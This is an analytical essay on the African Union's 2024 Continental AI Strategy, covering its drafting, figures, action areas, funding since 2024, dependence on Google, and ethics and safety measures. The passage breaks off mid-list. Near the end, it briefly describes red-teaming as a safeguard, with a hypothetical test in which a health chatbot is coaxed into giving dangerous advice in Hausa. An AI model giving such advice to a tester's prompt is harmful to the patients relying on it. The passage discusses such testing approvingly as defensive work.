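# The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024: What It Says and What It Asks For

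## Where the strategy came from and how it is built

The *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is the first common policy on artificial intelligence (AI) of the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states based in Addis Ababa. Ministers from the member states endorsed it in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024. It is 63 pages long and covers the years 2025 to 2030. The AU treats AI mainly as a tool for development that can improve harvests, clinics, schools and public services, and it treats controlling AI's risks as a condition for achieving this.

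The AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, drafted the strategy and is to coordinate the work. The Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, endorsed it. Regional economic communities, such as ECOWAS in West Africa and the EAC in East Africa, form a level between the AU and national governments. The strategy builds on Agenda 2063, the AU's fifty-year development plan, which has seven "aspirations" for the continent.

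### From Sharm el-Sheikh to Accra

The strategy began with a meeting of ministers for communication and information technology in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in October 2019. Egypt's minister, Amr Talaat, called for an African expert group to develop a common approach to AI, according to the African Union's report of the meeting. The other ministers took up the idea in paragraph 15 of the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019), which, among many other requests, asked member states to set up a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African stance, a training framework for the whole continent and a think tank that would recommend joint projects.

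The group first met in Cairo on 3 and 4 December 2019. DataGuidance's *African Bodies* reported at the time that its members discussed an African strategy and a unified position, and compared what Ethiopia, Cameroon, Uganda, Algeria and Egypt were doing. There was then little visible ministerial activity for almost four years, but other African bodies continued to work on AI. In 2021, the AU's development agency and an expert panel published a report on AI for development, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights passed a resolution calling on states to keep AI under human control.

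In November 2023 the ministers' committee met in Addis Ababa and approved a Conceptual Framework on AI, which set the main elements of the strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its 44th session, which the African Union (2024) dates to 14 and 15 February 2024, and told the Commission to speed up work on the strategy.

The Commission held online consultations in April, had a draft in May, and won the Council's endorsement in July, five months after receiving the mandate. The AU meant the strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, to be Africa's contribution to the UN Summit of the Future in September 2024, which probably explains some of the speed. A task force of AU departments, regional communities and UN agencies advised the drafters, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, gave technical support.

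The text moved quite a lot in the last two months. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), dated May, differs from the final version on several points of substance:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa's voice in global AI debates | An African Alliance on AI, as a "political block" of states, regional communities and AU leaders | A coordination mechanism under the Commission's oversight |
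| Research and advice on governance | A regional AI Observatory | An Advisory Board on AI |
| Cost | "ZZZ million", a placeholder | No figure |
| Movement of people with AI skills | Visa-free arrangements | "Facilitating movement" |
| Groups at risk of discrimination, in the executive summary | Ethnic minorities among them | Ethnic minorities absent |
| Who should act | No separate list | A call for action to the Commission, member states, the private sector and development partners |

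Most of these changes reduce member states' commitments or give more to the Commission. A government can visibly break a promise of visa-free travel, but not a promise of "facilitating movement". The missing cost matters more to anyone who has to carry out the plan, because the final text drops the placeholder without supplying a figure. The change on minorities is narrower than it looks, since the final text still lists "ethnic origin" elsewhere among the forbidden grounds of discrimination. The call for action, by contrast, gives each group of actors a list of tasks that an outsider can check.

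Sources give two dates for the strategy's adoption, 17 June and July 2024. Ministers for communication and information technology endorsed the strategy at an online session from 11 to 13 June. The AU then issued a press release, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). Its headline used the word "adopt", but the release noted that the text still had to go to the Executive Council in July. allAfrica reported that the release appeared on the AU's website on a Monday, which was 17 June. Digital Policy Alert's online policy tracker gives that day as the adoption date in its entry *Adopted Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, while the OECD's tracker gives July in its entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

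The strategy's approval is better dated to July than to June, because the June meeting was a committee stage. The Council met in Accra on 18 and 19 July. In an interview reported by CGTN (2024), Amani Abou-Zeid, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, said on Friday 19 July that the Council had approved the strategy "yesterday", meaning 18 July. The web page for the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) followed on 9 August.

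### What the endorsement commits anyone to

The Council spent one line on the strategy. In the African Union's *Decisions* (2024) it is paragraph 28(b) of a decision on the reports of several ministerial committees, the same decision in which the Council backed Egypt's bid to host the 2027 African Games. The verb is "endorses". Requests follow it:

- Member states are to support the strategy's implementation and take an active part in global negotiations on AI governance.
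- The Commission is to hold an African conference on AI in 2025, write AI strategies for critical sectors such as education and health, and send the text to the UN Secretary-General.
- Development banks, partners and the private sector are to find money.

The strategy does not bind governments. States don't ratify it, and a state that ignores it breaks no law. The Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, does place legal duties on the states that ratify it. The African Union itself presented the strategy in June as guidance to African countries. Digital Policy Alert files it as a "design requirement" under a "bi- or plurilateral agreement", and a developer who saw only that label could easily mistake it for a rule about how to build AI systems. Any force the strategy gains will come from domestication, the AU's word for turning a continental policy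 into national policy or law, and the strategy leaves the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for that with the member states.

Before making any endorsements, the ministers recalled a standing moratorium on new AU bodies and stressed that the decision should have no "financial, legal and structural implications" for the Union. The endorsement alone therefore creates none of the boards and centres that the strategy proposes, and provides no money for them. The strategy calls for African AI to rely mainly on African investment, but the AU, which is to coordinate the effort, depends mostly on outside funding. At the same session, the Council approved an AU budget of $608 million for 2025, with international partners to cover about 58% of the total and 77.5% of programme spending.

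### Development first

The Continental AI Strategy acknowledges that there is no universal definition of AI. It defines AI broadly, as computer systems that simulate the processes of human intelligence to reach objectives that humans have set. It lists many abilities, from learning and sensing to planning, acting autonomously and being creative, but does not make clear whether a system must have all of them or just one. The May draft also distinguished narrow AI, which performs a specific task, from "strong" AI, which would match the full range of human thought and did not yet exist. The final text omits this distinction.

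This loose definition does little harm in a development plan. A ministry that copied it into a statute would have more trouble, because the list includes the ability to "optimise procedures and parameters", which a good deal of ordinary software can do.

The priorities are clearer in the vision statement, which shifted its focus from AI to Africa itself between May and July. The May version described AI that is Africa-centric, responsible, ethical, and good for people and growth. The July version describes a prosperous and integrated Africa that is a "key player in the global AI landscape", with responsible and African-centric AI at the centre of its growth. The mission is to use AI to speed up social and economic change, keep its risks to people and countries low, and build up what member states need to do both.

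The strategy then sets out eight guiding principles. The first, "Local First", is the most characteristic of the strategy. Under it, AI in Africa should first address African problems, such as healthcare delivery, food security, clean energy, climate change and water management, using African solutions and local talent and respecting local customs. A government can apply the principle by asking a vendor which of the country's problems its product would solve. The principle does not help when the local option is not the best one, for instance when a foreign system works better than the domestic one, and the strategy does not discuss that case.

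The other principles are less distinctive:

- "People-centred" repeats a sentence of "Local First" almost word for word and adds the needs of rural and remote areas.
- "Human Rights and Human Dignity" ties AI to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and to international human rights law.
- "Peace and Prosperity" covers safety, security and the natural environment.
- "Inclusion and Diversity" has the list of forbidden grounds of discrimination, and singles out the empowerment of women.
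- "Ethics and Transparency" warns against bias, widening inequality and loss of culture. The word "transparency" is new since May, and only the heading changed: the paragraph under it has nothing on the subject.
- "Cooperation and Integration" asks states and AU bodies to build the capacity for African countries to manage their own data and AI.
- "Skills Development, Public Awareness and Education" promises teaching inside and outside schools.

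The drafters then connect AI to Agenda 2063 with a table that has a row for each of the seven aspirations. Three rows, shortened, give the flavour:

| Aspiration | What it covers | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| A prosperous Africa | Jobs, housing, education, agriculture, natural resources, climate | AI in priority sectors; use by private firms to raise productivity |
| A peaceful and secure Africa | Conflict resolution, human security, less violent crime | Africa's role in global security and AI-driven warfare; disinformation |
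| An Africa with a strong cultural identity | Heritage, languages, film, music, values such as Ubuntu (the community before the individual) | Ethical AI that protects heritage and languages; media and culture as a priority sector |

The table's prosperity row lists ways AI might help achieve prosperity, but its peace row lists ways AI might threaten peace, namely warfare and disinformation. The table is an index of topics and doesn't explain how AI would bring about any of the seven aspirations, so readers have to look for that in the later chapters.

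### The economic case

The Continental AI Strategy also makes an economic case for AI, but its figures are inconsistent. It cites a 2017 study by the accounting firm PwC, which estimated that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, or 14% of global GDP. Three pages later it cites the same study for a gain in Africa of up to $1.5 trillion, "or 6% of the continent's GDP". Yet its passage on the African free trade area puts the continent's combined GDP at roughly $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion about 44% of GDP.

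The drafters put Africa's economy at $3.4 trillion. $1.5 trillion is about 44% of that, and 6% of it is about $204 billion. For $1.5 trillion to equal 6% of Africa's economy, the economy would have to be worth $25 trillion, more than seven times the drafters' figure, and it could not plausibly grow that much by 2030.

The May draft says the African economy stands to gain "up to $1.5 trillion, 8 or 6% of the continent's GDP". The stray 8 looks like a footnote number copied from another document along with the sentence, so the drafters may have taken the figure second-hand. A tenth of the $15.7 trillion global benefit is $1.57 trillion, and the draft later says that capturing "just 10% of the global AI market" could bring substantial growth. The $1.5 trillion therefore seems to be what Africa would gain if it captured a tenth of the global benefit, with that condition lost in copying. This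 reconstruction is unconfirmed, and it doesn't explain the 6%.

The strategy also includes a more credible estimate that was absent in May. It cites the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that generative AI, which produces text and images, could add $2.2 to $4.4 trillion a year worldwide. If Africa took 5% of that, it would gain $110 to $220 billion a year. The multiplication is correct, and the result equals 3% to 6.5% of African GDP. But the strategy gives no reason for choosing 5%. Its own figures put Africa at only about 3% of world output and 1.8% of the world's large data centres, so 5% assumes that the continent will gain more from AI than its current shares would suggest.

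The strategy concludes from the $1.5 trillion figure that "the marginal return on investment in AI is high". That doesn't follow even if the figure is right, because a large total gain doesn't show what the next dollar invested would earn. The strategy is more convincing when it admits, right beside the McKinsey estimate, that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa "is lacking". An official who needs a number can defend the range of $110 to $220 billion if they also state the 5% assumption, but would do better to avoid the $1.5 trillion.

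### Fifteen action areas, under five headings or six

The policy has fifteen action areas, grouped under broader headings called focus areas. The numbers below come from the executive summary, and the grouping follows the chapters of the main text.

| Focus area | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | 1. AI governance and regulation, regional and national |
| Benefits | 2. AI in the public sector<br>3. AI in priority sectors such as agriculture, health and education<br>4. AI in private firms, including small ones<br>5. Start-ups |
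| Capabilities | 6. Datasets and computing infrastructure<br>7. Information integrity, media and information literacy<br>8. Skills and talent<br>9. Research and innovation |
| Risks | 10. Ethical principles<br>11. Technical standards for safety and security |
| Investment | 12. Public and private investment |
| Cooperation | 13. Cooperation within Africa<br>14. African participation in global AI governance<br>15. Partnerships with the rest of the world |

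The table has six focus areas. The foreword and the executive summary have five, because they include governance under risks. Section 2.4 of the main text lists governance separately and last, though the chapters that follow cover it first. The difference doesn't affect the policy, but two governments that report progress "by focus area" could divide their reports differently. Action areas are a safer basis for reporting, because the final text lists fifteen throughout. The May draft gave fourteen in one place and sixteen in another, partly because its summary left out media literacy. Each of the final fifteen matches the strategic objective of the same number, which the AU hopes to reach by 2030.

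Each chapter begins with a description of the situation, followed by "high-level recommendations" and then "associated actions". The two lists overlap a good deal. In the agriculture chapter, for example, both include the proposal to designate a centre of excellence (an institution that collects research and experience for the whole continent). The associated actions are usually more concrete, so someone drawing up a work plan should start with them.

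Action area 10 has no chapter under its own name. The chapter in its place covers gender equality, inclusion and diversity, and the action to write ethics guidelines for Africa is listed under governance.

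## Putting AI to use and building the capacity for it

The Continental AI Strategy calls for the use of AI in public services, in four priority sectors (agriculture, health, education and climate adaptation), in private firms and in start-ups. Its chapters on these subjects list 34 actions. Thirteen of them, including nine of the eleven for agriculture, health and climate adaptation, consist wholly or partly of sharing experience, raising awareness or designating a centre of excellence.

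| Area | Actions | Sharing, awareness or centres | A more concrete action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 6 | 1 | Pilot projects in selected countries, then a rollout |
| Agriculture | 3 | 3 | None |
| Health | 4 | 3 | AI tools for infectious diseases and for maternal and child health |
| Education | 9 | 1 | Checks on AI systems before schools use them |
| Climate adaptation | 4 | 3 | Early-warning systems for floods, droughts and storms |
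| Private firms | 3 | 1 | A study of where African AI firms may have an advantage |
| Start-ups | 5 | 1 | Common tax and intellectual property rules |

The count includes actions that pair general "support" for adoption with an exchange of experience, so a stricter reader would get a lower number.

### What the AU wants AI to do

The Continental AI Strategy expects AI to help governments pay benefits, collect taxes, maintain utilities, manage traffic and serve people in more languages. It proposes small experiments with development partners and companies, followed by a rollout across the continent. The experiments are meant to "demonstrate the benefits" of AI, but the strategy gives no criteria for deciding which ones to expand and which to stop. It also proposes a regional database of AI systems in government use. The European Commission's research centre has compiled one for the EU with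 686 entries, and an outsider could easily check whether Africa has an equivalent.

Agriculture is one of the strategy's top three sectors, along with health and education, yet it has the shortest list of actions. Small-scale tools already diagnose crop diseases, predict prices and advise farmers. The AU plans to designate a centre of excellence to share such cases, which is cheap because an existing institution can take on the task. Sharing cases helps if good tools exist that ministries haven't heard of, but it doesn't help farmers without a phone signal. The text also refers to both "a centre" and "centres" for each sector, so it is unclear how many designations would complete the task.

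One health action goes further and calls for AI tools for conditions that particularly affect African countries. The strategy doesn't say who should develop them. It also mentions the ethical problem of relying on algorithms for patient care, but the only remedies it offers in this chapter are more awareness and shared experience.

The Continental AI Strategy gives ministries of education more guidance. A ministry could begin with "pre-emptive validation mechanisms", which are checks on AI tutors or marking tools before schools adopt them, and with frameworks for what teachers and students should know about AI. The strategy calls the value of AI in education "unproven" and asks governments to weigh it against urgent needs, a caution missing from its recommendations for the other sectors.

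On climate adaptation, the strategy cites the World Meteorological Organization's finding that weather, climate and water hazards directly affected more than 110 million Africans in 2022 and caused over $8.5 billion in damage. Early-warning systems are the only action proposed here that would produce a working service.

The strategy advises private firms to choose AI that suits their country's industries, such as robotics for machinery makers or image recognition for food processors. It proposes supporting start-ups with funding, awards, a toolkit, and common rules on tax and intellectual property. Common rules could let a company in a small country sell across the continent without facing different laws in each country. Setting these rules may be the hardest of the 34 actions, since each state would have to change its own laws.

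African AI companies are concentrated in a few countries. The strategy counts more than 2,400 organisations working on AI in Africa, 726 of them in South Africa. Lerato Mataboge, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, said in 2025 that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received more than 83% of AI start-up funding in the first quarter of that year, according to AU-PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*. A common market could give founders in other countries the customers they need to attract investors. It could also help firms from those four countries take over their neighbours' markets, a risk the strategy doesn't discuss.

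### Electricity, data and computing

Most of these uses need electricity, internet connections, data and computers that much of the continent lacks. The strategy notes that power cuts are common in most African countries and that many users rely on generators as their main supply. It recommends exploring renewable energy for networks and data centres, but the list of actions that follows includes nothing on electricity or broadband. Providing this infrastructure would cost far more than an AI budget could cover. According to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026), about 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity, and the continent's funding shortfall for all infrastructure is $68 to $100 billion a year.

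The strategy asks each government to adopt a policy opening non-personal data to AI developers within the AU Data Policy Framework, the AU's 2022 guidance on governing and sharing data. It also proposes regional data pools, for instance on climate, and a regional instrument to guide cross-border data transfers. The pools will probably need the instrument, because each country may set its own conditions for releasing data. A model that forecasts drought in the Horn of Africa, for example, would need records from several countries.

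The instrument is supposed to follow the Malabo Convention. Akana and King'ori point out in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* that only 15 of the 55 member states had ratified the treaty, which limits its influence. The new instrument would therefore rest partly on a treaty that doesn't bind most members.

The Continental AI Strategy is more optimistic about open data, but its evidence is old. It cites a 2019 study for the statement that "a third" of African countries, 25 of them, have open data portals, although 25 out of 55 is 45%. It also acknowledges that most public and private data remains inaccessible and that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans.

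The shortage of computing is easier to measure. The strategy counts 5,364 large data centres in the world in 2023 and says Africa had 1.8% of them, or about 97. It puts Africa's share of the world's population at 15%. If data centres were distributed by population, Africa would have about 805, some 708 more than it had. Twelve pages later the strategy puts the population share at 18%, which fits its figure of 1.46 billion people better. At that share, Africa would have about 966 data centres, and the shortfall would be almost 870.

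The Continental AI Strategy also states, without a source, that Africa meets only about 10% of its demand for data centres. This figure may restate the population comparison, since 1.8% is a tenth of 18%, so an official should be careful about quoting it as a separate measurement.

Counting buildings is a crude way to measure computing, because one large site can hold more machines than dozens of small ones. More recent figures measure capacity. At the Addis Ababa meeting, the AU Commission's deputy chairperson, Selma Malika Haddadi, put Africa's share of the world's AI computing at 1%, AU-PIDA reported. In January 2026, News Ghana put the continent's share of data-centre capacity at less than 1%. These figures suggest that the building count overstates Africa's share of computing, but they don't show a fall from 1.8%, because they measure different things. Africa has a tenth of the world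 average per person by the building count and about an eighteenth by Haddadi's figure.

The clearest change since 2024 is political. To expand computing, the strategy proposes studying what Africa needs and holding forums to encourage investment, neither of which would buy hardware. A year later, Haddadi was calling for data centres that run on renewable power and for regional computing hubs. Ndege (2026) reported in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* that AI was the main focus when African leaders met in Nairobi on 12 May 2026.

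Regional computing hubs make sense for countries that can't afford their own, but they depend on the broadband and the data instrument as much as on the computers. The strategy notes that African researchers already struggle to use computers abroad because of weak connections and data sovereignty rules. Researchers using a hub in a neighbouring country could face both problems.

### Skills and research

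To build AI skills, the strategy proposes teaching young children basic coding, mathematics and logical thinking. Secondary schools would add AI, and universities would teach its technical and ethical sides. Vocational colleges would cover how AI changes particular jobs. The strategy also calls for training for teachers, judges, journalists, diplomats and members of parliament, and special programmes for school dropouts and unemployed young people who have finished their studies.

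The associated actions are mostly needs assessments, model curricula, toolkits and courses for trainers. They don't specify how many people to train. Mataboge estimated in 2025 that Africa had 3% of the world's AI talent, but without a target nobody can tell what share would count as success. Training also won't help much if trainees then leave. The strategy acknowledges this and calls for policies to "attract and retain" talent, but doesn't suggest any.

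The Continental AI Strategy says that Africa's investment in AI research is insignificant and doesn't show up in patents or in the citations of leading journals. It says researchers should have powerful processors, cloud computing, datasets and money to attend conferences. Yet its actions on research are to map research gaps, raise awareness, study how people use AI, and connect African centres with each other and with the rest of the world. A separate action on cooperation promises joint programmes and "financial support" for research projects, again without giving an amount.

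### Who is to pay

Two of the strategy's chapters deal with money, and they fit together poorly. The investment chapter calls for mainly African funding, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities". It also describes the African private sector's current contribution as insignificant. The actions it proposes are readiness assessments, a toolkit and efforts to raise awareness.

The chapter on partnerships proposes a financing strategy, technical and financial help from foreign governments and companies, and a regional fund for responsible AI that would combine development, private and philanthropic money. It also schedules two forums on "Financing Responsible AI for Africa" between 2025 and 2030.

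A government could follow both chapters by paying for most of its AI itself and seeking foreign money for the rest. But the strategy has no budget and no target for the African share, so nobody will be able to check whether the money came mainly from Africa. Many governments also have little to spend. News Ghana, citing the African Development Bank, reports average public debt of 66% of GDP in 2024, with more than 20 countries in debt distress or at high risk of it.

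The mismatch between plans and means is older than the strategy. Turobov (2025) examined 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 in *Strategic paradox*, an analysis for the University of Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy. The language became more practical over those years. Early texts called AI "the last invention of humanity", while a 2021 text praised Promagric, a tool that diagnoses crop diseases from a picture. The means did not keep up. In 2020, the AU wanted all Africans to have a connection of at least 6 megabits per second by 2030, but it reported that same year that nearly 300 million of them lived more than 50 kilometres from a fibre or cable connection.

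Turobov warns that a vision this far ahead of its means may exceed what institutions can fund, enforce and sustain. But he also sets out the case for the AU's approach, which openly acknowledges the shortages and treats them as a reason to act. On this view, the plan comes before the money because it is meant to raise the money, by giving ministers a common goal and partners something to support.

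The disagreement is over whether plans like this attract resources. The 99 documents can't settle that, because they record what the AU said and most are communiqués or general digital policies. Turobov himself proposes that the decisive test be whether the strategy's near-term targets are met. The money, computing and training that have arrived since 2024 give an early indication.

### What has arrived since 2024

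The largest sums have been pledged but not yet provided. In April 2025, a summit in Kigali produced the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (AI Expo Africa, 2025), which announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. According to ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*, the money is to come from public, private and philanthropic sources. TechArena's *Global AI Summit Launches Africa’s AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025) reported 54 signatories, including the AU, while News Ghana reported 52 countries.

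Nine months later, News Ghana reported that the fund existed largely on paper, with no binding formula for contributions, no public timetable, and no clear membership for the council meant to oversee it. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful because someone had at least worked out a cost. The promised fund is about 300 times as large as the AI-related funding African start-ups had raised in the previous two years, which was a little over $200 million.

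The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched a smaller scheme in Nairobi in February 2026. Their AI 10 Billion Initiative aims to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 for entrepreneurs, regional data infrastructure, policy and skills (iAfrica, 2026). The bank's announcement, *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (eTrade for all, 2026), gives a target of 40 million jobs. That is $250 per job, so nearly all the jobs would have to come from AI's wider effects on the economy rather than the spending itself. In October a UNDP delegation visited the bank to move the scheme "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026).

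In November 2026 the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort, according to *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026).

Commitments with a named recipient are much smaller. Google's *A New Blueprint to empower Africa’s next generation of AI builders* announces $2.25 million for the UN Economic Commission for Africa and two partners to build a Regional Data Commons. This resembles the strategy's regional data pools, although its purpose is to modernise public data and the money is foreign. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* reports seven partnerships between African AI builders and European companies, under a G7-endorsed programme that UNDP runs with Italy.

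The AU has the most to show in training. On 17 February 2026, the AU Commission and Google signed a memorandum of understanding, which the African Union (2026) describes as guided by the Continental AI Strategy. Its five priorities are infrastructure, skills, research, start-ups and governance. Alongside the memorandum, Google announced AI training for African public officials and free access to its Gemini Pro and NotebookLM tools, with support for languages such as Amharic. Google also aims to train 3 million students and teachers by 2030. Infrastructure is the first of the five priorities, but the AU's announcement does not specify an amount of funding or computing power.

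More training followed:

- In August, Google extended a free one-year AI subscription for students from six African countries to 27, as Whitehead (2026), in *Google Extends Free Student AI Offer From Six African Countries to 27*, reported.
- In September, the African Development Bank, UNDP, Google and the training company Apolitical launched a free course for public officials, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026).
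- By November, a programme to teach advanced AI at African universities had reached lecturers from five South African universities, with money from Google's charitable arm, as Whitehead (2026), in *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities*, reported.

This gives the defence of AU planning some support, since Google signed an agreement that refers to the AU's strategy. But Google might have offered much the same without the strategy, and so far it has offered mostly courses and software, which are cheaper to provide than the electricity and computing that Africa lacks most.

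### The dispute over dependence

Google's large role in the training has led to an argument about control. In *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates*, an opinion piece for TechTrendsKE, George Kamau accepts that training officials is useful but objects that the same officials write procurement rules and digital strategies. If they learn on one company's tools, those tools may become the default. Government contracts often run for three to five years, renewal terms tend to favour the existing supplier, and switching gets more expensive as an office builds its work around one system. Training also adds no computing capacity under African control. Kamau also worries that teachers' use of AI in schools produces data that may do more for a foreign company's products than for African research.

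Spiniello (2026) argues in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* that procurement decisions, technical standards and the cost of switching suppliers help determine whose rules take effect in practice. The AU may therefore take part in global talks on AI while others keep control of the infrastructure, which could limit its influence abroad.

The AU and Google both describe the agreement as a way out of dependence. The AU says it will build "sovereign digital capacity", and Charles Murito, Google's regional director for government affairs, said it would move the continent "from digital access to digital agency". The claim has some merit, because a ministry whose staff don't understand AI can't negotiate well with any supplier, and free tools reach people whom the promised billions have not reached.

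The strategy supports both sides. Its chapter on public services recommends partnerships with companies "to access advanced AI technologies and expertise", which fairly describes the Google agreement. Its chapter on investment calls for African money to come first so that Africa controls its own AI.

Kamau bases his forecast on how suppliers and government offices usually behave, and he gives no example of an African government that the agreement has already tied to Google. The risk still seems real, particularly where an office moves its daily work and records onto one company's system. Governments can reduce it by insisting, when they buy a system, on the right to audit it, take their data out and connect rival products. Kamau wants the AU Commission to set common procurement standards, so that member states bargain together and small countries don't face the largest technology companies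 alone.

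## Ethics, risks, safety and security

The African Union's strategy groups the risks of AI into four categories. The table puts the risks and their remedies side by side because the strategy lists the risks early and spreads the remedies across later chapters.

| Class of risk | Examples | Actions that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, fresh water for cooling data centres, electronic waste | None, only a recommendation to study energy-efficient data centres |
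| System-level | Biased decisions, breaches of privacy | Impact assessments, public registers, contests to find faults |
| Structural | Lost jobs, wider gender gaps, the AI divide, generative AI's use of protected material | A labour-market study, training for women and vulnerable groups |
| Risks to African values | Disinformation, election manipulation, foreign influence, unlawful surveillance, appropriation of indigenous knowledge | Media literacy, AI in African languages |

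Bias and loss of privacy are faults of particular systems, so a buyer can check for them. A bank can test a loan model on past applications to see whether it rejects women more often than men with the same income. Testing the model will not show how many clerks will lose their jobs once every bank uses one, so job losses need a different remedy.

The Continental AI Strategy doesn't rank the risks by likelihood or severity. It leaves that to later research and to an "African AI risk profile" that the AU is to develop. Until that profile exists, a government that can afford only one or two safeguards gets little help in choosing.

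Environmental risks get the weakest follow-up in the strategy. The AU wants many more data centres, and the strategy warns that cooling them threatens regions already short of water, but none of its actions covers water, emissions or waste. Two years later, *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Amani Africa, was still urging the AU to examine the problem.

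The strategy lists the small amount of African heritage online so far as a factor favouring AI in Africa, because it leaves that heritage less open to misuse. It also warns that models with too little indigenous material may marginalise the communities that material comes from. Digitising African languages and traditions helps models represent them, but it also makes the material accessible to any company that wants to train on it. The strategy supports digitisation but has no rule on asking communities for consent or paying them.

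### Ethics on African terms

Action area 10 calls for ethical principles that protect human rights, African culture and values, children, and intellectual property. These principles are based on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which already binds the states that ratified it, so they have a stronger legal basis than a new code of ethics would. Someone denied a benefit by a biased algorithm could in principle complain of discrimination under the Charter without waiting for an AI law.

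The Continental AI Strategy also invokes Ubuntu, but it gives no case in which putting the community first would change a decision. Suppose a health ministry wants to pool patient records to train a model that detects malaria. Ubuntu might favour pooling them for everyone's benefit, while the right to privacy favours asking each patient for consent. The strategy endorses both values but doesn't explain how to choose between them.

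The strategy plans guidelines on AI ethics "adapted to Africa context" to address cases like this. It doesn't specify who will write them or set a separate date for them. For now, it relies on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which UNESCO's member states adopted unanimously in 2021. The recommendation has ten principles, including human autonomy, accountability and non-discrimination. The African guidelines would add little if they only repeated these principles.

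The strategy is more practical on inclusion. It raises the concern that generative models in English spread the worldview of richer countries, and calls for AI that works in local languages, including those with little digital text to learn from. Voice assistants in these languages could help people who can't read use public services. The strategy also calls for giving priority to research for people with disabilities, offering incentives to women who start AI businesses, and adapting tools to remote areas. None of these actions has a target for the number of languages or users to reach.

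The strategy offers children less protection than its executive summary promises. It recommends updating child-safety laws to cover AI and training the police and regulators who apply them, but none of the actions listed under safety include these measures, even though the strategy lists AI-generated images of child sexual abuse among the threats. The UNESCO guidance it cites is more specific for ministries of education and proposes an age limit for children's independent conversations with generative AI.

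### How the safeguards would work

In an ethical impact assessment, a project team works out whom an AI system may harm and how. The strategy calls for these assessments before and after release. For a system that selects households for cash payments, the team would check before launch whether the data leave out people without phones or identity papers, and would talk to the communities affected. A few months later, it would send field workers to a sample of rejected households and correct the errors they found. The strategy doesn't specify who carries out the assessment or whether a bad result can stop a launch, and an assessment won't protect many people if a team can review its own product and ignore the result.

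The Continental AI Strategy is clearest about the public registers. Each entry would list an AI system in use, the groups and individuals it may affect, any incidents, and a way to complain. A rejected applicant could then learn that an algorithm had played a part in the decision, which is often hard to find out. But registers depend on agencies reporting their own systems and mistakes. The strategy also doesn't specify whether police and intelligence services must take part. Without them, the registers would miss much of the unlawful surveillance that the strategy counts among the main risks.

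The strategy proposes incentives for citizens to take part in bounty contests, which pay outsiders who find faults in a system, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose. For example, a tester might try to get a health chatbot that behaves well in English to give dangerous advice in Hausa. Such testing suits Africa because foreign developers may not have tested their systems in most of the continent's many languages. The strategy does not promise citizens the access to systems or the protection from lawsuits that they would need.

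Procurement standards may be the quickest safeguard to use, because a government can write conditions into a contract without passing an AI law. It could refuse to buy any system that lacks an impact assessment and an entry in the register. This conflicts somewhat with the chapter on public services, which calls for "innovation-friendly" procurement. Officials who take that to mean fewer conditions will weaken the standards.

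Another action is to "ensure explainability", so that people can learn why a system reached its decision. AI systems may not yet be able to explain themselves fully, according to the executive summary, so a ministry can't ensure this for the most complex models. Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, a critique for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, finds that the strategy strongly endorses transparency but leaves the details of implementation underdeveloped. This criticism is right about explainability but a bit harsh on the registers, because the strategy specifies their contents.

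Action area 7 covers media and information literacy, the skills to find, check and judge information. The AU is to complete a regional framework with UNESCO, train "all government officials and policymakers", hold an annual awareness week and run campaigns against the accidental spread of false content. Literacy can help someone pause before forwarding a fake video, but it leaves much of the burden of spotting the fake on the person who receives it.

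It also does little when the state is behind the deception. *Priorities for Africa*, a Stimson Center policy brief by Tombe and Kilungu, describes Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024. Protesters used AI to explain the bill and translate material about it. Networks of pro-government accounts, many created that June and July, posted duplicate text and AI-generated pictures of demonstrators with Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling. A deepfake of President William Ruto admitting failure also went viral. The government ordered an internet shutdown.

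Training officials in media literacy wouldn't have solved that. The strategy also recommends a legal framework to regulate digital platforms, but in this case the regulator would have been a government that Tombe and Kilungu accuse of using AI-made content itself. The independent oversight bodies that the strategy proposes would matter more here than media literacy training.

### What counts as safe

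Under the African Union's strategy, an AI system is safe and secure if unauthorised or malicious people can't get into it, its data don't leak, and operators quickly find, fix and isolate any breach. This definition mostly covers security and leaves out harm from the system's own errors. A diagnostic tool that missed one malaria case in five would meet it if the tool was secure. Other chapters fill part of this gap, such as the governance chapter, which suggests that regulators may need to approve AI used as a medical device.

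The drafters then widen the subject with three groups of threats:

- In digital life, they list cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation, child sexual abuse images, gender-based violence through technology and illegal surveillance.
- In politics, they fear that synthetic media will wear down democratic engagement and trust in government.
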